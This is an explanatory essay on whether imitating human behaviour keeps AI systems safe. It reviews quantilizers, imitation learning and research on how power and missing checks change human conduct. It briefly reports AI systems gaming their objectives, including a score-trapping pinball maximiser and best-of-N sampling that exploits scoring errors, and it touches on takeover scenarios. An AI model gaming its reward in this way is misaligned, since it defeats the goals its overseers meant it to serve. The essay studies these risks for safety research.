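# How Humans Behave When Given Broad System Access and Unchecked Power

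## Why the harm rate of an imagined human matters

Research on how people behave when they hold power over others ranges from psychology experiments to audits of police databases, court records of fraud and the history of dictatorships. Most of it isn't about AI, but it matters for AI because some proposals for safer systems have the system do what a person would do in its place, or something close to it. Such a system inherits whatever chance there is that the person would do serious harm. If that chance is tiny, the proposals look attractive. Nobody has measured it, because nobody has ever worked with the access and speed of an advanced AI system and so few constraints.

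Power here is the discretion and the means to impose one's will on others. Reach is how many people, systems or assets one decision can affect. A check is anything that can detect, block, reverse or punish an action, such as an audit log, a second signature or a court. The harm rate is the chance that a decision is harmful. Multiplying it by the size of the harm gives the expected harm per decision.

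### How a quantilizer works

The dependence on human behaviour is easiest to state for the quantilizer. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced it in 2015 as an alternative to systems that search for the single action with the highest score on a stated goal. Such systems are a problem because the people who state the goal never manage to include everything they care about. MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper*, gives the example of a system that is given the task of making money on the stock market and doesn't take into account whether it causes a crash.

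A quantilizer starts from a base distribution D that its designers trust, which assigns a probability to each possible action. It ranks the actions by the stated goal, keeps only the top fraction q, and picks one of those at random in proportion to their probabilities under D. At q = 1 it imitates D, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximiser over the actions that D contains.

Taylor suggested that D be the set of actions a human might take, weighted by how likely the human is to take them. Few people asked to reduce cancer deaths would do it by spreading another fatal illness, so that plan has almost no probability under D, however well it scores. The ranking still lets the system do better than a typical person. MIRI called the result a compromise between a human and a maximiser.

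Suppose 1,000 traders each submit one plan, and the plan with the highest expected profit would make a fortune by crashing the market. A maximiser is certain to choose that plan. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 chooses at random from the ten most profitable plans, so it has a 1 in 10 chance of choosing the ruinous one. That is a hundred times the chance of choosing it at random from all 1,000 plans.

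### The guarantee and its condition

That factor of a hundred is 1/q, the most by which a quantilizer can multiply the expected harm. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives a version of the proof in which D comes explicitly from human demonstrations. It splits an action's true value into the part the designers wrote down as the goal and the part they left out. An action's hidden cost is whatever it loses on the second part. The reasoning is that a good teacher who forgets to mention something will still show it by example, so the teacher's own actions should have a low average hidden cost, k.

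A quantilizer discards some actions and scales up the probabilities of the rest, so it takes any action *a* with probability at most D(*a*)/q. The expected hidden cost is the sum, over all actions, of probability times cost. If no cost is negative, multiplying each probability by at most 1/q multiplies the sum by at most 1/q. The quantilizer's expected hidden cost is therefore at most k/q.

Suppose that at each decision a person has a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing something with a hidden cost of 100 units, and otherwise does no hidden harm. This harm rate gives k = 0.00001 × 100 = 0.001. With q = 0.01, the bound is 0.001 / 0.01 = 0.1 units per decision, which corresponds to one harmful act in 1,000 decisions. The system reaches that bound only if every harmful act ranks in the top 1 per cent, which is plausible because theft, coercion and seizing resources are often quick ways to reach a goal.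 Any error in k changes the bound in proportion. If the person is actually a hundred times more dangerous, the bound is a hundred times higher.

The bound is sensitive to the condition about negative costs, which are hidden benefits of an action. Carey extends the proof to cases where these benefits occur but never exceed some ceiling *b*. The bound then becomes k/q + *b*(1 − q)/q, and in the example a ceiling of 0.001 units nearly doubles it, to 0.199. It rises because k is now a net figure, in which a person's hidden harms and hidden good deeds partly cancel, and a system that selects on the stated goal may keep the harms and lose the good deeds. If hidden benefits have no ceiling, a quantilizer has no guarantee for any q below 1, and only plain imitation keeps its limit of k.

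Long runs of decisions are also a problem, as MIRI acknowledged when it announced the idea. If harm comes from single acts, the expected harms add up. But some harms need a sequence of steps, each harmless by itself. A system that quantilizes separately at each of two steps with q = 0.01 can make a particular pair of actions 10,000 times as likely as under D, and this multiplier is larger for longer sequences.

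Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same cap on hidden cost does better on the stated goal. So unless the designers learn more about the hidden costs, they can make the system safer only by raising q, which makes it less useful, or by finding a base distribution with a smaller k.

Nobody runs a quantilizer of this exact kind on important decisions, and LessWrong's reference entry *Quantilization* describes it as more of a theoretical tool than a buildable design. A similar method, best-of-N sampling, is easy to build. It draws N answers from a language model and keeps the one that a scoring model rates highest. An answer can win only if it is among the N draws, so selection can make it at most N times as likely, the same limit as for a quantilizer with q = 1/N. Within that limit, rare bad answers become more common if they happen to have the trait being selected for. According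 to *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), best-of-N sampling can favor answers that exploit errors in the score when the score is accurate only on typical answers. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a common pattern in which stronger selection improves the true quality of the answers up to a threshold and worsens it after that.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simple games, using recorded human play as D. The maximiser gamed the score in all three, for instance by trapping a pinball between two bumpers indefinitely. The quantilizers did better than the maximiser in every game, but clearly better than plain imitation in only one. In two of the games, the human demonstrators were the experimenter and a student volunteer, who had no power over anyone and nothing to gain from cheating.

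### The person whom nobody has observed

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares the base distribution to a large heap of apples with a single rotten one, so a random pick is very likely safe. It asks where such a trusted heap comes from and how anyone would estimate its average error. For a human base distribution, the answers depend on the particular person and the position they are in.

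Paul Christiano's *Against mimicry* considers a "copycat" that predicts what its user would do and does it. Christiano pictures the user operating the AI by remote control, with outputs in exactly the same format as the AI's own. One can be confident that such a copycat will not plot to take over the world, Christiano writes, "unless that's what you would do in its place", so the assurance depends on how the user would behave there. The person at the remote control is the imagined demonstrator, a hypothetical human who holds an AI system's access, reach and freedom from checks, and whose actions the system would imitate.

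Other guarantees for imitation also depend on what the human would do. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) designed a learner that asks its human demonstrator for help when it is unsure. They proved that if an event would have been unlikely with the human in charge throughout, its likelihood with the learner in charge is bounded. The proof does not show that the learner makes an event unlikely if it would have been likely with the human in charge.

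The imagined demonstrator has wider access than the people in most studies and faces none of the checks they do. A clerk who looks up a former partner's address misuses one record, while someone with full control of the system could copy, alter or erase every record with one command. Wider access makes each harmful act larger, and it may also make harmful acts more frequent because there is more to gain. Nearly all figures on misconduct describe people who expect audits, nosy colleagues and possibly prison, so a low figure could reflect conscience, fear or any mix of the two.

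Time in the role is easy to overlook. A laboratory session might last an hour, while an AI system could hold its position for years and make more decisions in a day than an official makes in a career. Even a constant harm rate would add up over that many decisions, and a human's rate may not stay constant if, as several theories hold, power changes people. The last difference is how the person got the role. D could describe a random adult, an applicant for the post, an officer who passed a background check or somebody who competed with rivals for the job. Differences among these people that power did not cause are selection effects, which can lower the harm rate if screening removes dishonest people or raise it if ambition brings them in.

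Cohen and Hutter's *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025) makes the best case for optimism. Its argument is that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few who did would accept human extinction, so a system that gained such control and accepted extinction would be a very poor imitation of any human. This is hard to fault as an argument about extinction, but it applies much less to harm short of extinction, and humans have done a great deal of that. The historical premise also covers only what people managed to do while others resisted them, so it doesn't show what some of them would have done if they had the means.

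An earlier forum post, *Just imitate humans*, proposed putting a group of people in a house with a computer, recording what they type in response to what appears on the screen, learning their behaviour from the recording, and then running a great many copies much faster than a human thinks. The people could be happy and earnestly trying to follow instructions. A commenter objected that humans are "reasonably benign" while they have little power compared with others, but that this changes in unusual situations. The people in the house would have no power while being recorded, whereas their copies would have a lot.

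Cold Takes' *AI safety seems hard to measure* calls this difficulty the King Lear problem, after the king who had to judge his daughters before he gave them his kingdom. How people behave when they have no power over you is weak evidence of how they will treat you once they do. The essay applies this point to AI systems that behave well under supervision, but it applies equally to the humans those systems would copy.

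### Asking a language model for a good person

One could try to choose a better demonstrator. In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Adam Jermyn (2022) suggests getting D from a language model trained on human text, using a prompt that begins "You are a good person who wants to accomplish" and then names the task. The model would probably describe how a good person would do the task. But Jermyn notes that it might instead continue as someone who wrongly believes they are good, since that person fits the prompt equally well.

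Asking a model to imitate a person who is also extremely capable produces better plans but increases the danger. Jermyn gives the example of a biologist who invents something very beneficial that also happens to make engineered pandemics more likely, which is a risk of making any human more capable. Drawing many samples and keeping the best adds to the danger, since the best sample may not resemble any real person. A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* adds that language models learn partly from fiction, which skews their picture of what humans do. Even a perfect prompt only selects which people the model imitates. Most of the good people who wrote the training text had ordinary reach and ordinary checks, so the model would have to guess how they would act with broad access and no checks.

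A prediction of what a human would do can go wrong for reasons unrelated to human character. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) studied systems that pursue a reward but are penalized for straying from a model that predicts human actions. They argue that in an unprecedented situation, a careful predictor must assign some probability to acts the human would never commit, because it has too little evidence to rule them out. A reward-seeking system, they argue, can exploit that probability. They proved that the problem eases extremely slowly with more training data. Christiano gives a simpler example, in which a robot that can stack blocks only slowly copies a human who stacks them quickly but fails one time in twenty. The robot may match the human best by failing every time.

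Even a flawless imitator of a human would have that human's harm rate. Errors of imitation add to that rate and are a separate research problem.

### What evidence there is

No group of real people matches the imagined demonstrator on all four counts, so the estimate has to come from groups that match on one or two. Experiments can assign power at random, which removes selection effects and shows the effect of power itself, but their stakes are small and their sessions are short. Comparing similar people with and without an audit or an observer isolates the effect of a check.

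Records of misused police, intelligence and company data come closest to an AI system's position in one respect: the people in them had privileged access, meaning permission to see or change systems and records that most people cannot. Cases of fraud and sabotage by insiders, people who misuse access that an organisation granted them, add information about motives and the size of losses. Both kinds of record mostly list people who were caught, but a base rate (how often something happens in a stated population over a stated time) also requires a count of everyone who could have misused their access.

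People entrusted with the means to kill many are usually screened first and then closely supervised. Rulers with few checks also have enormous power, along with the freedom to use it and years in office, but there are not many of them, and most had to want the position badly to get it.

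## Theories of what power does to people

Different explanations of why powerful people do harm lead to different estimates for the imagined demonstrator. If power itself makes people worse, figures for ordinary clerks understate the danger. If bad people are drawn to power, the history of rulers overstates the danger from someone picked at random.

### Power corrupts

The best-known statement that power corrupts comes from a dispute about how to write history. Mandell Creighton, an Anglican clergyman, had written a history of the papacy that Lord Acton, a Catholic historian, thought far too gentle on the popes who set up the medieval Inquisition. In a letter of 5 April 1887, in the *Acton-Creighton Correspondence*, Acton refused to judge popes and kings "with a favourable presumption that they did no wrong". Acton argued that any presumption should go against them and grow with their power,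 and then wrote, "Power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely."

Acton meant this as a rule for historians and did not explain how power corrupts. The same passage contains two other explanations for why powerful people behave badly. Acton called great men "almost always bad men" even when they have influence without authority, so authority only makes already bad men worse. Acton also wanted historians to judge the powerful severely because the law had not. England would have hanged an ordinary murderer, but no court tried Elizabeth I, who Acton had heard asked a gaoler to murder Mary, Queen of Scots.

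In reply, Creighton conceded that powerful men usually behave worse than most people, but explained it differently. Creighton argued that people who do wrong for an institution or an idea are still doing wrong, but that it troubles their conscience less than wrongdoing for private gain. Creighton also thought it dangerous to have a clear ideal of society, because the medieval Church had one and the result was the Inquisition. If that's right, an imagined demonstrator with no interest in money or status could still do enormous harm for a cause, and statistics on theft and fraud would not help predict it.

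In a critique of Acton in the electronic library Eliohs, the historian Herbert Butterfield pointed out that Acton's maxim that power tends to corrupt could excuse a historical figure as easily as condemn one. If office corrupts whoever holds it, the office is partly to blame for a ruler's crimes. For the designers of a system that imitates people, this would mean that choosing a decent person to imitate gives them little protection.

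In *The Powerholders* (1976), Temple University psychologist David Kipnis proposed that controlling people makes the powerful respect them less. Brian Martin explained the mechanism in a 1992 review for the anarchist paper *Freedom*. People respect others partly because they see them as running their own lives. When a worker carries out a boss's order, the boss credits the order, so the worker seems less autonomous and less deserving of respect, and becomes easier to exploit. In Kipnis's experiments, bosses rated subordinates who seemed self-motivated much higher than those who seemed to need instructions, although the work was identical.

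Kipnis later extended the argument to technology. A surveillance tool controls the people it monitors, but it also gives its operator the impression that those people have no will of their own. He was pessimistic about remedies because the usual ones ignore what power does to the person holding it.

On this theory, the damage comes from using power rather than just having it. Each successful act of control makes the next easier to justify, so people should get worse gradually. A manager who persuades rather than commands should change little. The imagined demonstrator would be at high risk, since they could direct many people without hearing a refusal. The theory explains less about secret misuse, because someone who reads a stranger's medical file isn't controlling the stranger's behaviour and so has no obedience to misread.

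### Power frees people to act

Dacher Keltner, Deborah Gruenfeld and Cameron Anderson published the approach-inhibition theory of power in 2003. They defined power as a person's relative capacity to change other people's states by giving or withholding resources or by punishing them. They took the idea of two brain systems from the psychologist Jeffrey Gray. The approach system drives people towards rewards, while the inhibition system interrupts what they are doing and makes them look for threats.

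According to the approach/inhibition theory of power, powerful people have more money, attention and opportunities than others, and fewer people can punish them. Threats therefore activate their inhibition system less often, and rewards keep their approach system active. They then pay more attention to possible gains and less to what might go wrong. Their mood improves, and they think more automatically, relying on shortcuts. Finally, they act on impulses that someone with less power would hold back. The reverse happens to people without power, who become watchful, careful and attentive to what others want.

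Many of the original examples of the approach-inhibition theory of power are petty. Psych Safety's summary, *Power, Approach, and Inhibition*, lists taking second helpings, eating messily, interrupting and flirting. Fraud and violence are much more serious, and a person who loses the inhibition against interrupting may still be inhibited from killing. Still, *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025), a meta-analysis of 813 samples, found the theory well supported as an account of how power affects thought, feeling and behaviour.

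The theory doesn't require bad motives, and the same loss of inhibition might lead a shy person to speak up for a colleague. The change should begin as soon as someone feels safe and well supplied, and weaken if threats return. Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson listed accountability and an unstable hierarchy among the restraints on this effect. A person who suddenly received an AI system's access and answered to nobody would face neither, so the theory predicts unusually impulsive behavior from the first day.

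In *How Power Affects People*, Guinote (2017) accepts most of this but disputes the emphasis on pleasure. One study of monkeys found that dominant animals had raised levels of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in motivation, but subordinates took more cocaine when they had the chance. Guinote argues that power mainly makes people pursue their current goals harder, and that these are usually the goals of their job. When researchers asked business managers in 15 countries about their aims, business growth consistently came first. The drawback is that powerful people tend to neglect secondary goals, especially other people's needs.

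This is a problem for quantilizers even when the demonstrator means well. Carey argued that the hidden cost would be low because a good demonstrator shows by example what they forgot to write down. If power narrows a demonstrator's attention to the stated goal, their demonstrations will include less of what the goal left out, and k will rise.

### Power brings out what is already there

Another view is that power only removes people's reasons for hiding motives they already had. Nautilus' *Why power brings out your true self* explains that power frees people from depending on others, so they can ignore others' concerns and pursue their own aims. Sturm and Antonakis (2015) write in *Interpersonal Power* that power can profoundly change people and also gives them freedom to express themselves.

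If power amplifies traits, it should make some people behave better. Guinote cites Chen, Lee-Chai and Bargh, who found that people who treat relationships as an exchange of favours acted more selfishly when they had power, while people who feel responsible for others' needs acted more generously. Foulk (2018), in *Being the boss is not always good*, reports that agreeable employees were less prone to abusive behaviour when they felt powerful, and takes this as a challenge to the idea that Acton's prediction is universal.

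If power makes 95 people in 100 somewhat kinder and the other five more ruthless, average conduct may improve while serious harm becomes more common. The kindness of the 95 wouldn't make a quantilizer safe, because the quantilizer may select the harmful acts and discard the good ones.

The amplification view has two versions, which differ on whether careful selection would solve the problem. In the simpler version, power reveals a stable character, so designers could choose someone good and expect that person to stay good. In Guinote's version, power amplifies the "active self", the part of a person's self-knowledge that is in use at the time. Long-standing traits and values are in use most of the time, so they guide much of what a powerful person does, but passing desires and the task at hand also matter. Powerful people's behavior therefore varies more from one situation to the next. Even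 a kind person is sometimes angry or tempted, and on this view power makes them more likely to act on those feelings. A system that imitated this person over millions of decisions would reproduce that behavior too.

The kind of power may also matter. The University of Kent's *Power corrupts but can also ennoble the same person* reports that power over other people was associated with aggression and exploitation, while control over one's own life had the opposite effect. The imagined demonstrator would have a great deal of both, and the finding doesn't indicate which effect would be stronger.

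### Checks keep people honest

In Plato's *Republic*, written in the fourth century BC, Glaucon argues that people behave justly only because they can't get away with injustice. He doesn't hold this view himself, but he makes the case as strong as possible because he wants to hear Socrates refute it.

In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon tells of a shepherd, an ancestor of Gyges of Lydia, who finds a gold ring in a chasm after an earthquake. The ring makes him invisible when he turns its setting inward. He gets himself sent to the palace, seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the throne. Glaucon argues that if a just man and an unjust man each had such a ring, both would steal from the market, enter any house they liked and kill or free whomever they wished. People would privately think a man a fool if he had the ring and refused to use it, but they would praise him in public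 for fear of being wronged themselves. On this argument, people would most like to wrong others without being punished, but they agree not to wrong one another because their greatest fear is being wronged without redress, and justice is that agreement.

Socrates answers by dividing the soul into three parts: reason, spirit (the source of anger and pride) and appetite. In a just person, reason rules and each part does its own work. Someone who uses the ring to steal and kill strengthens the appetites until they take over, and is then ruled by cravings that can never be satisfied. Socrates therefore considers the tyrant, who seems free to do anything, the most wretched of people, and adds that ruling makes the tyrant even more unjust. Near the end, he concludes that a person should act justly with or without the ring.

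That argument answers the claim that injustice pays, but it doesn't show that many people would resist the ring. Socrates thought well-ordered souls were rare. Even in the ideal city of the *Republic*, the guardians go through years of education and are still forbidden to own private wealth.

The economist Gary Becker gave the role of checks a mathematical form in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). A person commits an offence if its expected utility is greater than that of spending the time on something else. With a gain Y, a probability p of conviction and a punishment equivalent to losing f, the expected utility is

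EU = p · U(Y − f) + (1 − p) · U(Y),

where U is the value the person puts on an outcome. For someone who is indifferent to risk, this reduces to Y − pf. Suppose a theft would bring in $10,000 and the punishment is equivalent to losing $300,000. With a 5 per cent chance of conviction the expected punishment is $15,000, so the theft doesn't pay. With a 1 per cent chance it is $3,000, and the theft pays well. Becker's view was that criminals need not have different basic motives from other people, since they may simply face different gains and costs.

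Becker left room for other influences, such as an upbringing that makes people law-abiding. One can add conscience to the simple version as m, the amount a person would give up to avoid doing the wrong. The person then offends if Y > pf + m. For the imagined demonstrator p is zero, so the condition becomes Y > m. Wide access also makes Y larger, so an m that keeps a clerk honest may not be enough to stop the demonstrator.

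The formula also shows why good conduct under supervision is hard to interpret. As long as the expected punishment exceeds the gain, a clerk with no conscience behaves exactly like a clerk with a strong one. The difference appears only when somebody removes the check, and then it should appear at once. Glaucon in effect claims that m is close to zero for everyone. Becker's theory does not assume this, and a person with a large enough m would behave well with the ring on.

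### The wrong people get power

Even if power changes nobody, it may attract people who are more likely to abuse it. In a review in Freedom, Martin writes that hierarchies create positions that attract the ambitious, unscrupulous and ruthless. Suppose that 20 people in 1,000 would abuse a certain post, and that half of those 20 apply for it but only a tenth of the other 980 do. That makes 10 would-be abusers among 108 applicants, or about 9 per cent, compared with 2 per cent of the whole group. If a background check then turns away eight of the ten, along with a tenth of the honest applicants, the share falls back to about 2 per cent, and nobody's character has changed at any point.

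There is decent evidence that people reach power for reasons unrelated to honesty. Guinote reports that dominance, the drive to gain power over others, is the trait that best predicts who rises. Dominant people seem competent even when they are no more competent than others. Leadership correlates at 0.60 with seeming intelligent but only 0.27 with being intelligent. In one survey, three quarters of British MPs called decisiveness the most important attribute of a prime minister, while 32 per cent considered honesty important. These findings suggest that the selection process does little to stop dishonest people, though they don't show that dishonesty helps people rise.

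Keltner, Van Kleef and colleagues (2008), in *A Reciprocal Influence Model of Social Power*, take nearly the opposite view. They argue that because subordinates can band together against a bully, groups give power to people who advance the group's interests, then use gossip and reputation to restrain them. Some of the evidence comes from student fraternities and sororities, where outgoing members gained standing. This shows the value of being sociable, but not of being trustworthy. The argument also depends on followers who can withdraw their support, whereas the imagined demonstrator needs no followers and would lose nothing if people gossiped.

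Good people could also become worse after gaining power. Fair Observer's *Power paradox* describes people who gain power through empathy and generosity, then lose both. If so, even a perfectly accurate test of character before an appointment would be misleading about the person's later behavior.

Comparing managers with their staff can't separate the effects of power from those of selection. Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues note in *Does power corrupt the mind?* that when moral reasoning varies with rank, power may have changed the reasoning, people who reason in a certain way may have sought promotion, or something else may have caused both. Random assignment avoids this problem, and Keltner told PBS that randomly giving people power in the laboratory is enough to make them more impulsive and less ethical. If that holds up, selection can't be the whole explanation. If it were, a random adult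 who suddenly received an AI system's access would behave no worse than before, and the danger would come from sampling people who had competed for the position.

### Where the predictions differ

These explanations can all be partly true, and Acton combined three of them in a single paragraph. Taken separately, though, they lead to different predictions about who gets worse, how quickly, and whether adding checks or choosing better people helps more.

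| Explanation | Who behaves worse? | When? | Do checks matter more than character? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power corrupts (Kipnis's version) | Nearly everyone who regularly controls others | Gradually, with use | Yes, if they limit the use of control; good character gives little protection |
| Power frees people to act | Most people become less inhibited, for better or worse | At once, while they feel secure | Yes, because they bring back the sense of threat |
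| Power amplifies traits | People with selfish traits or goals; generous people improve | At once, varying with the situation | No |
| Checks keep people honest | Anyone whose gain exceeds the cost to their conscience; for Glaucon, everyone | At once, when the check goes | Yes |
| The wrong people get power | Nobody changes; the holders were worse beforehand | Before they take up the position | No, so screening matters most |

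## Experiments that give people power

Researchers can give power at random to people who never sought it, so selection effects can't explain how those people use it. The power is always small, such as control over a few dollars or the right to dock a stranger's pay. These experiments can suggest a multiplier, meaning how many times more often people do harm when they have more power, but they can't provide the imagined demonstrator's harm rate.

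### Managers who could dock pay

In 1972, David Kipnis tested his ideas about power with 28 business students, each of whom managed workers in a simulated company. Half could give raises, cut pay or transfer workers, and the other half could only persuade them. *Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"* (MacLellan, 2013) reports that the managers with the extra powers tried to influence their workers 198 times and relied on persuasion in 32 of those attempts, or 16 per cent.

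The managers with powers also rated their workers lower, and those who tried hardest to influence a worker tended to give the lowest ratings. Managers without powers were almost three times as likely to attribute a worker's effort to the worker's own motivation. Kipnis also asked the managers whether they would like to meet the worker over a coffee or a Coke. Of those without powers, 79 per cent said yes, compared with 35 per cent of those who had powers. If each group had 14 people, that is 11 managers compared with 5.

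These results fit Kipnis's view that people lose respect for those they control. They aren't evidence of harm, though, because a manager can use power without hurting anyone, for example by offering a raise.

MacLellan could find no published replication of Kipnis's experiment and ran a pilot with seven students. Each student sent motivating emails to two fictitious workers who were said to be solving sudoku puzzles in another room. Three of the seven said they doubted the workers were real. Four of the students could raise pay by two dollars, threaten to deduct two dollars or fire a worker. MacLellan counted two uses of power in 28 attempts, against 84 per cent in Kipnis's experiment, but the count included only threats and left out the raises that all four of these students had offered. MacLellan suggested that norms of management had changed, but the two figures measure different things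 and seven students are too few to show such a change.

*When Power Does Not Corrupt* (Overbeck and Park, 2001) is a better challenge to Kipnis. Students exchanged emails in either a high-power role, where they decided the outcomes, or a low-power role, where they depended on those decisions. In one version, as MacLellan describes it, the roles were professor and student. In two studies, the powerful participants were better at telling the less powerful apart as individuals. In a third, the researchers added a task that directed the powerful participants' sense of responsibility towards the organisation, and this advantage weakened. So power need not make people inattentive to those below them, but working towards an organisation's goal can. This is a concern for any demonstrator who works towards a goal somebody else has written.

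### A game with real money

In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015) measured harm directly, in money. They separately varied two parts of power, how many people a leader controls and how much discretion the leader has.

Researchers recruited 478 students from three classes at a Swiss business school and randomly appointed 162 of them as leaders. Each leader made a single decision about the pay of one or three followers, who were in the same room but had no say in it. Everyone stayed anonymous.

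The default option paid the leader 220 points and each follower 190. A leader could instead give everybody 210, which raised the group's total. The other options paid the leader more at the followers' expense. The researchers called these antisocial, but used neutral labels with the students. Compared with the default, an antisocial choice took six points from the followers for every five the leader gained. A hundred points were worth $5.60, so a leader with one follower gained $2.80 from the ordinary antisocial choice, and the follower lost $3.36. Some leaders also had a "very antisocial" option, which tripled both the gain and the loss.

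| Followers | Options | Antisocial choice (leader / each follower) | Very antisocial choice (leader / each follower) | Estimated share of leaders choosing either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 270 / 130 | Not available | 39% |
| 3 | 3 | 270 / 170 | Not available | 61% |
| 1 | 4 | 270 / 130 | 370 / 10 | 59% |
| 3 | 4 | 270 / 170 | 370 / 130 | 78% |

Adding either followers or an option raised the share by about 20 percentage points, and adding both doubled it. The increase in power was small. When the researchers described similar games to 90 other students, the students rated the leader's power at 4.7 out of 7 with one follower and three options, and at 5.8 with three followers and four options.

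It's less clear that the leaders' characters changed. With three followers, the same total loss was split three ways, so each follower lost 20 points instead of 60. Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge that leaders may have felt they were doing less harm to each person, and compare this to stealing from taxpayers, where each person loses very little but the total can be enormous. The comparison is worrying because someone with an AI system's reach could spread a loss over millions of people.

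The fourth option has a different complication, because it raised the largest possible gain from 50 points to 150. In Becker's model, a bigger gain alone can change what someone does. A leader who would give up to 100 points to avoid doing wrong would refuse a gain of 50 but accept a gain of 150, without becoming any less scrupulous.

### The same leaders over fifteen decisions

In their second study, Bendahan and colleagues wanted leaders to know what others expected of them, so before appointing anyone they asked 270 students what a responsible leader should choose. About 81 per cent said the default, 16 per cent said the equal split, and 3.33 per cent said the antisocial option. The researchers told all the players these results. The final sample was 240 students, including 168 leaders.

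Each leader made fifteen decisions in three stages of five. They all started with one follower and three options. The researchers then picked 72 leaders at random and gave them two more followers in the second stage and a very antisocial option in the third. The other 96 leaders kept the powers they had started with. A hundred points were now worth $2, so the ordinary antisocial choice gained a leader $1 and the very antisocial one $3.

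Among leaders who had not endorsed the antisocial choice, 53 per cent of those with low power and 81 per cent of those with high power made one at least once in the last two stages. The gap was wider for repeated selfishness: 20 per cent of low-power leaders and 52 per cent of high-power leaders chose an antisocial option at least half the time. Even without extra power, students broke their own stated standard far more often than the poll suggested, so a harm rate based on what people say is right would have been much too low.

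The researchers had measured honesty with a personality questionnaire several weeks earlier. Honest leaders made fewer antisocial choices at the start, but extra power increased their antisocial choices about as much as it did other leaders'. The researchers concluded that honesty did not protect leaders from the effects of power, which is a little too strong. Honesty had a correlation of −0.30 with antisocial choices in the first stage and −0.22 in the last, so honest leaders still behaved somewhat better at the end. With 168 leaders, the study could also have missed a modest protective effect. Choosing an honest demonstrator would probably lower the starting rate of antisocial choices, but it might not stop the rate from rising with power.

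Testosterone made more difference to the rise in antisocial choices. The effect of power on that rise was more than twice as large in leaders with high testosterone in their saliva as in those with low testosterone.

Low-power leaders did not become more antisocial with practice. Their estimated chance of choosing antisocially in all five decisions of a stage was 14 per cent in the first stage, 13 per cent in the second and 15 per cent in the third. For high-power leaders, it was 20, 25 and 39 per cent. The rise from 20 to 25 per cent could easily have been chance, and the clear increase came when the $3 option appeared in the third stage. This counts slightly against Kipnis's prediction that behaviour gradually worsens as people use power, since repeatedly using the same small power did not make leaders more antisocial. However, a laboratory session is very short compared with years in a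 job.

### A second run of the game

Giurge and colleagues ran the one-decision game again at another European university, with payments in euros. They recruited 445 business students and analysed the choices of 149 leaders. From their counts, when leaders had three options, 24 per cent of those with one follower and 26 per cent of those with three followers chose either antisocial option. When leaders had four options, the shares were 53 per cent with one follower and 47 per cent with three. The share again roughly doubled from the least to the most power, but it started lower than in Switzerland.

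Most of this increase came from the extra option. Among leaders with three options, 25 per cent chose antisocially, compared with 51 per cent of leaders with four. The ordinary antisocial option was about as popular in both groups, at 25 and 29 per cent, but another 22 per cent of leaders with four options took the very antisocial one, which the other leaders didn't have. Becker's model predicts this if the gain goes up and conscience stays the same.

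Extra followers had no direct effect on what leaders chose, contrary to the Swiss result, but they did seem to affect how leaders thought. After learning how much power they would have, but before choosing the payments, the leaders took a standard test of moral reasoning. They read dilemmas, such as whether a doctor should give a patient in pain an overdose of painkillers, and said which considerations mattered most. The score is the percentage of weight they gave to principles of justice and the common good. Leaders with three followers scored 6.6 points lower than leaders with one, about half a standard deviation, although the dilemmas had nothing to do with the game.

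Giurge and colleagues suggest that weaker moral reasoning then led to more selfish choices, but they found this link only in a model they tried after their planned one fitted badly. They also excluded 14 leaders whose sessions were so small that followers might have been identifiable. With those leaders included, the main result, the effect of the extra option on selfish choices, was no longer statistically significant. Leaders may have behaved better when they could guess whom they were hurting.

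### When power improves conduct

In two experiments described by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), researchers first had participants come up with either favourable or unfavourable thoughts about cheating. Power then increased cheating among those with favourable thoughts and reduced it among those with unfavourable ones. The explanation is that power makes people more confident in whatever they are already thinking, which fits Guinote's view that passing thoughts matter as well as lasting traits.

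Lasting attitudes have a similar effect, as Chen, Lee-Chai and Bargh found when they had students divide work between themselves and people who weren't there. Who benefits also matters. Giurge and colleagues cite a finding by Dubois, Rucker and Galinsky that power increased lying when the lie helped the liar and reduced it when the lie helped somebody else. This is mildly reassuring about demonstrators who work for others, but Creighton's inquisitors also believed they were working for others.

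Li, Chen and Hildreth (2022), in *Powerlessness Also Corrupts*, found that people with less power told more lies to make themselves look good. This complicates every experiment that compares the powerful with the powerless, because the powerless aren't a neutral group. Someone with an ordinary job and ordinary independence may behave differently from both groups, and a multiplier would have to be applied to figures for such people.

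### What the pooled studies found

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, find different effects of power depending on the behaviour they cover. Zhang and Wei (2023) combined 132 samples from 95 articles and found that power was associated with more unethical behaviour, and status, the respect a person has from others, with less. The effects that operated through people's moral thinking were stronger where power distance, the acceptance of unequal power, was higher. The imagined demonstrator would have power without needing anyone's respect, which is the worse combination according to these results.

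*The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) pooled 106 results on donations, cooperation and other ways of helping, from 48 papers with 14,871 participants. Temporary feelings of power had no significant effect on helping overall. Effects were measured with Hedges's g, the difference between two group averages in standard deviations, where a negative value means that powerful people helped less. The average g was −0.10 in experiments that gave participants a powerful role or position, and −0.03 in those that asked them to recall having power. Neither average was distinguishable from zero. Eastern samples (−0.13) and Western samples (0.02) did not clearly differ.

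Visibility made a large difference. When other people could see the behaviour, powerful people helped considerably more (g = 0.75). When nobody could see it, they may have helped less (g = −0.37, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.76 to 0.02). If the pattern is real, experiments in which others can watch make powerful people look more helpful than they are in private, and the imagined demonstrator would probably behave more like the people whom nobody was watching.

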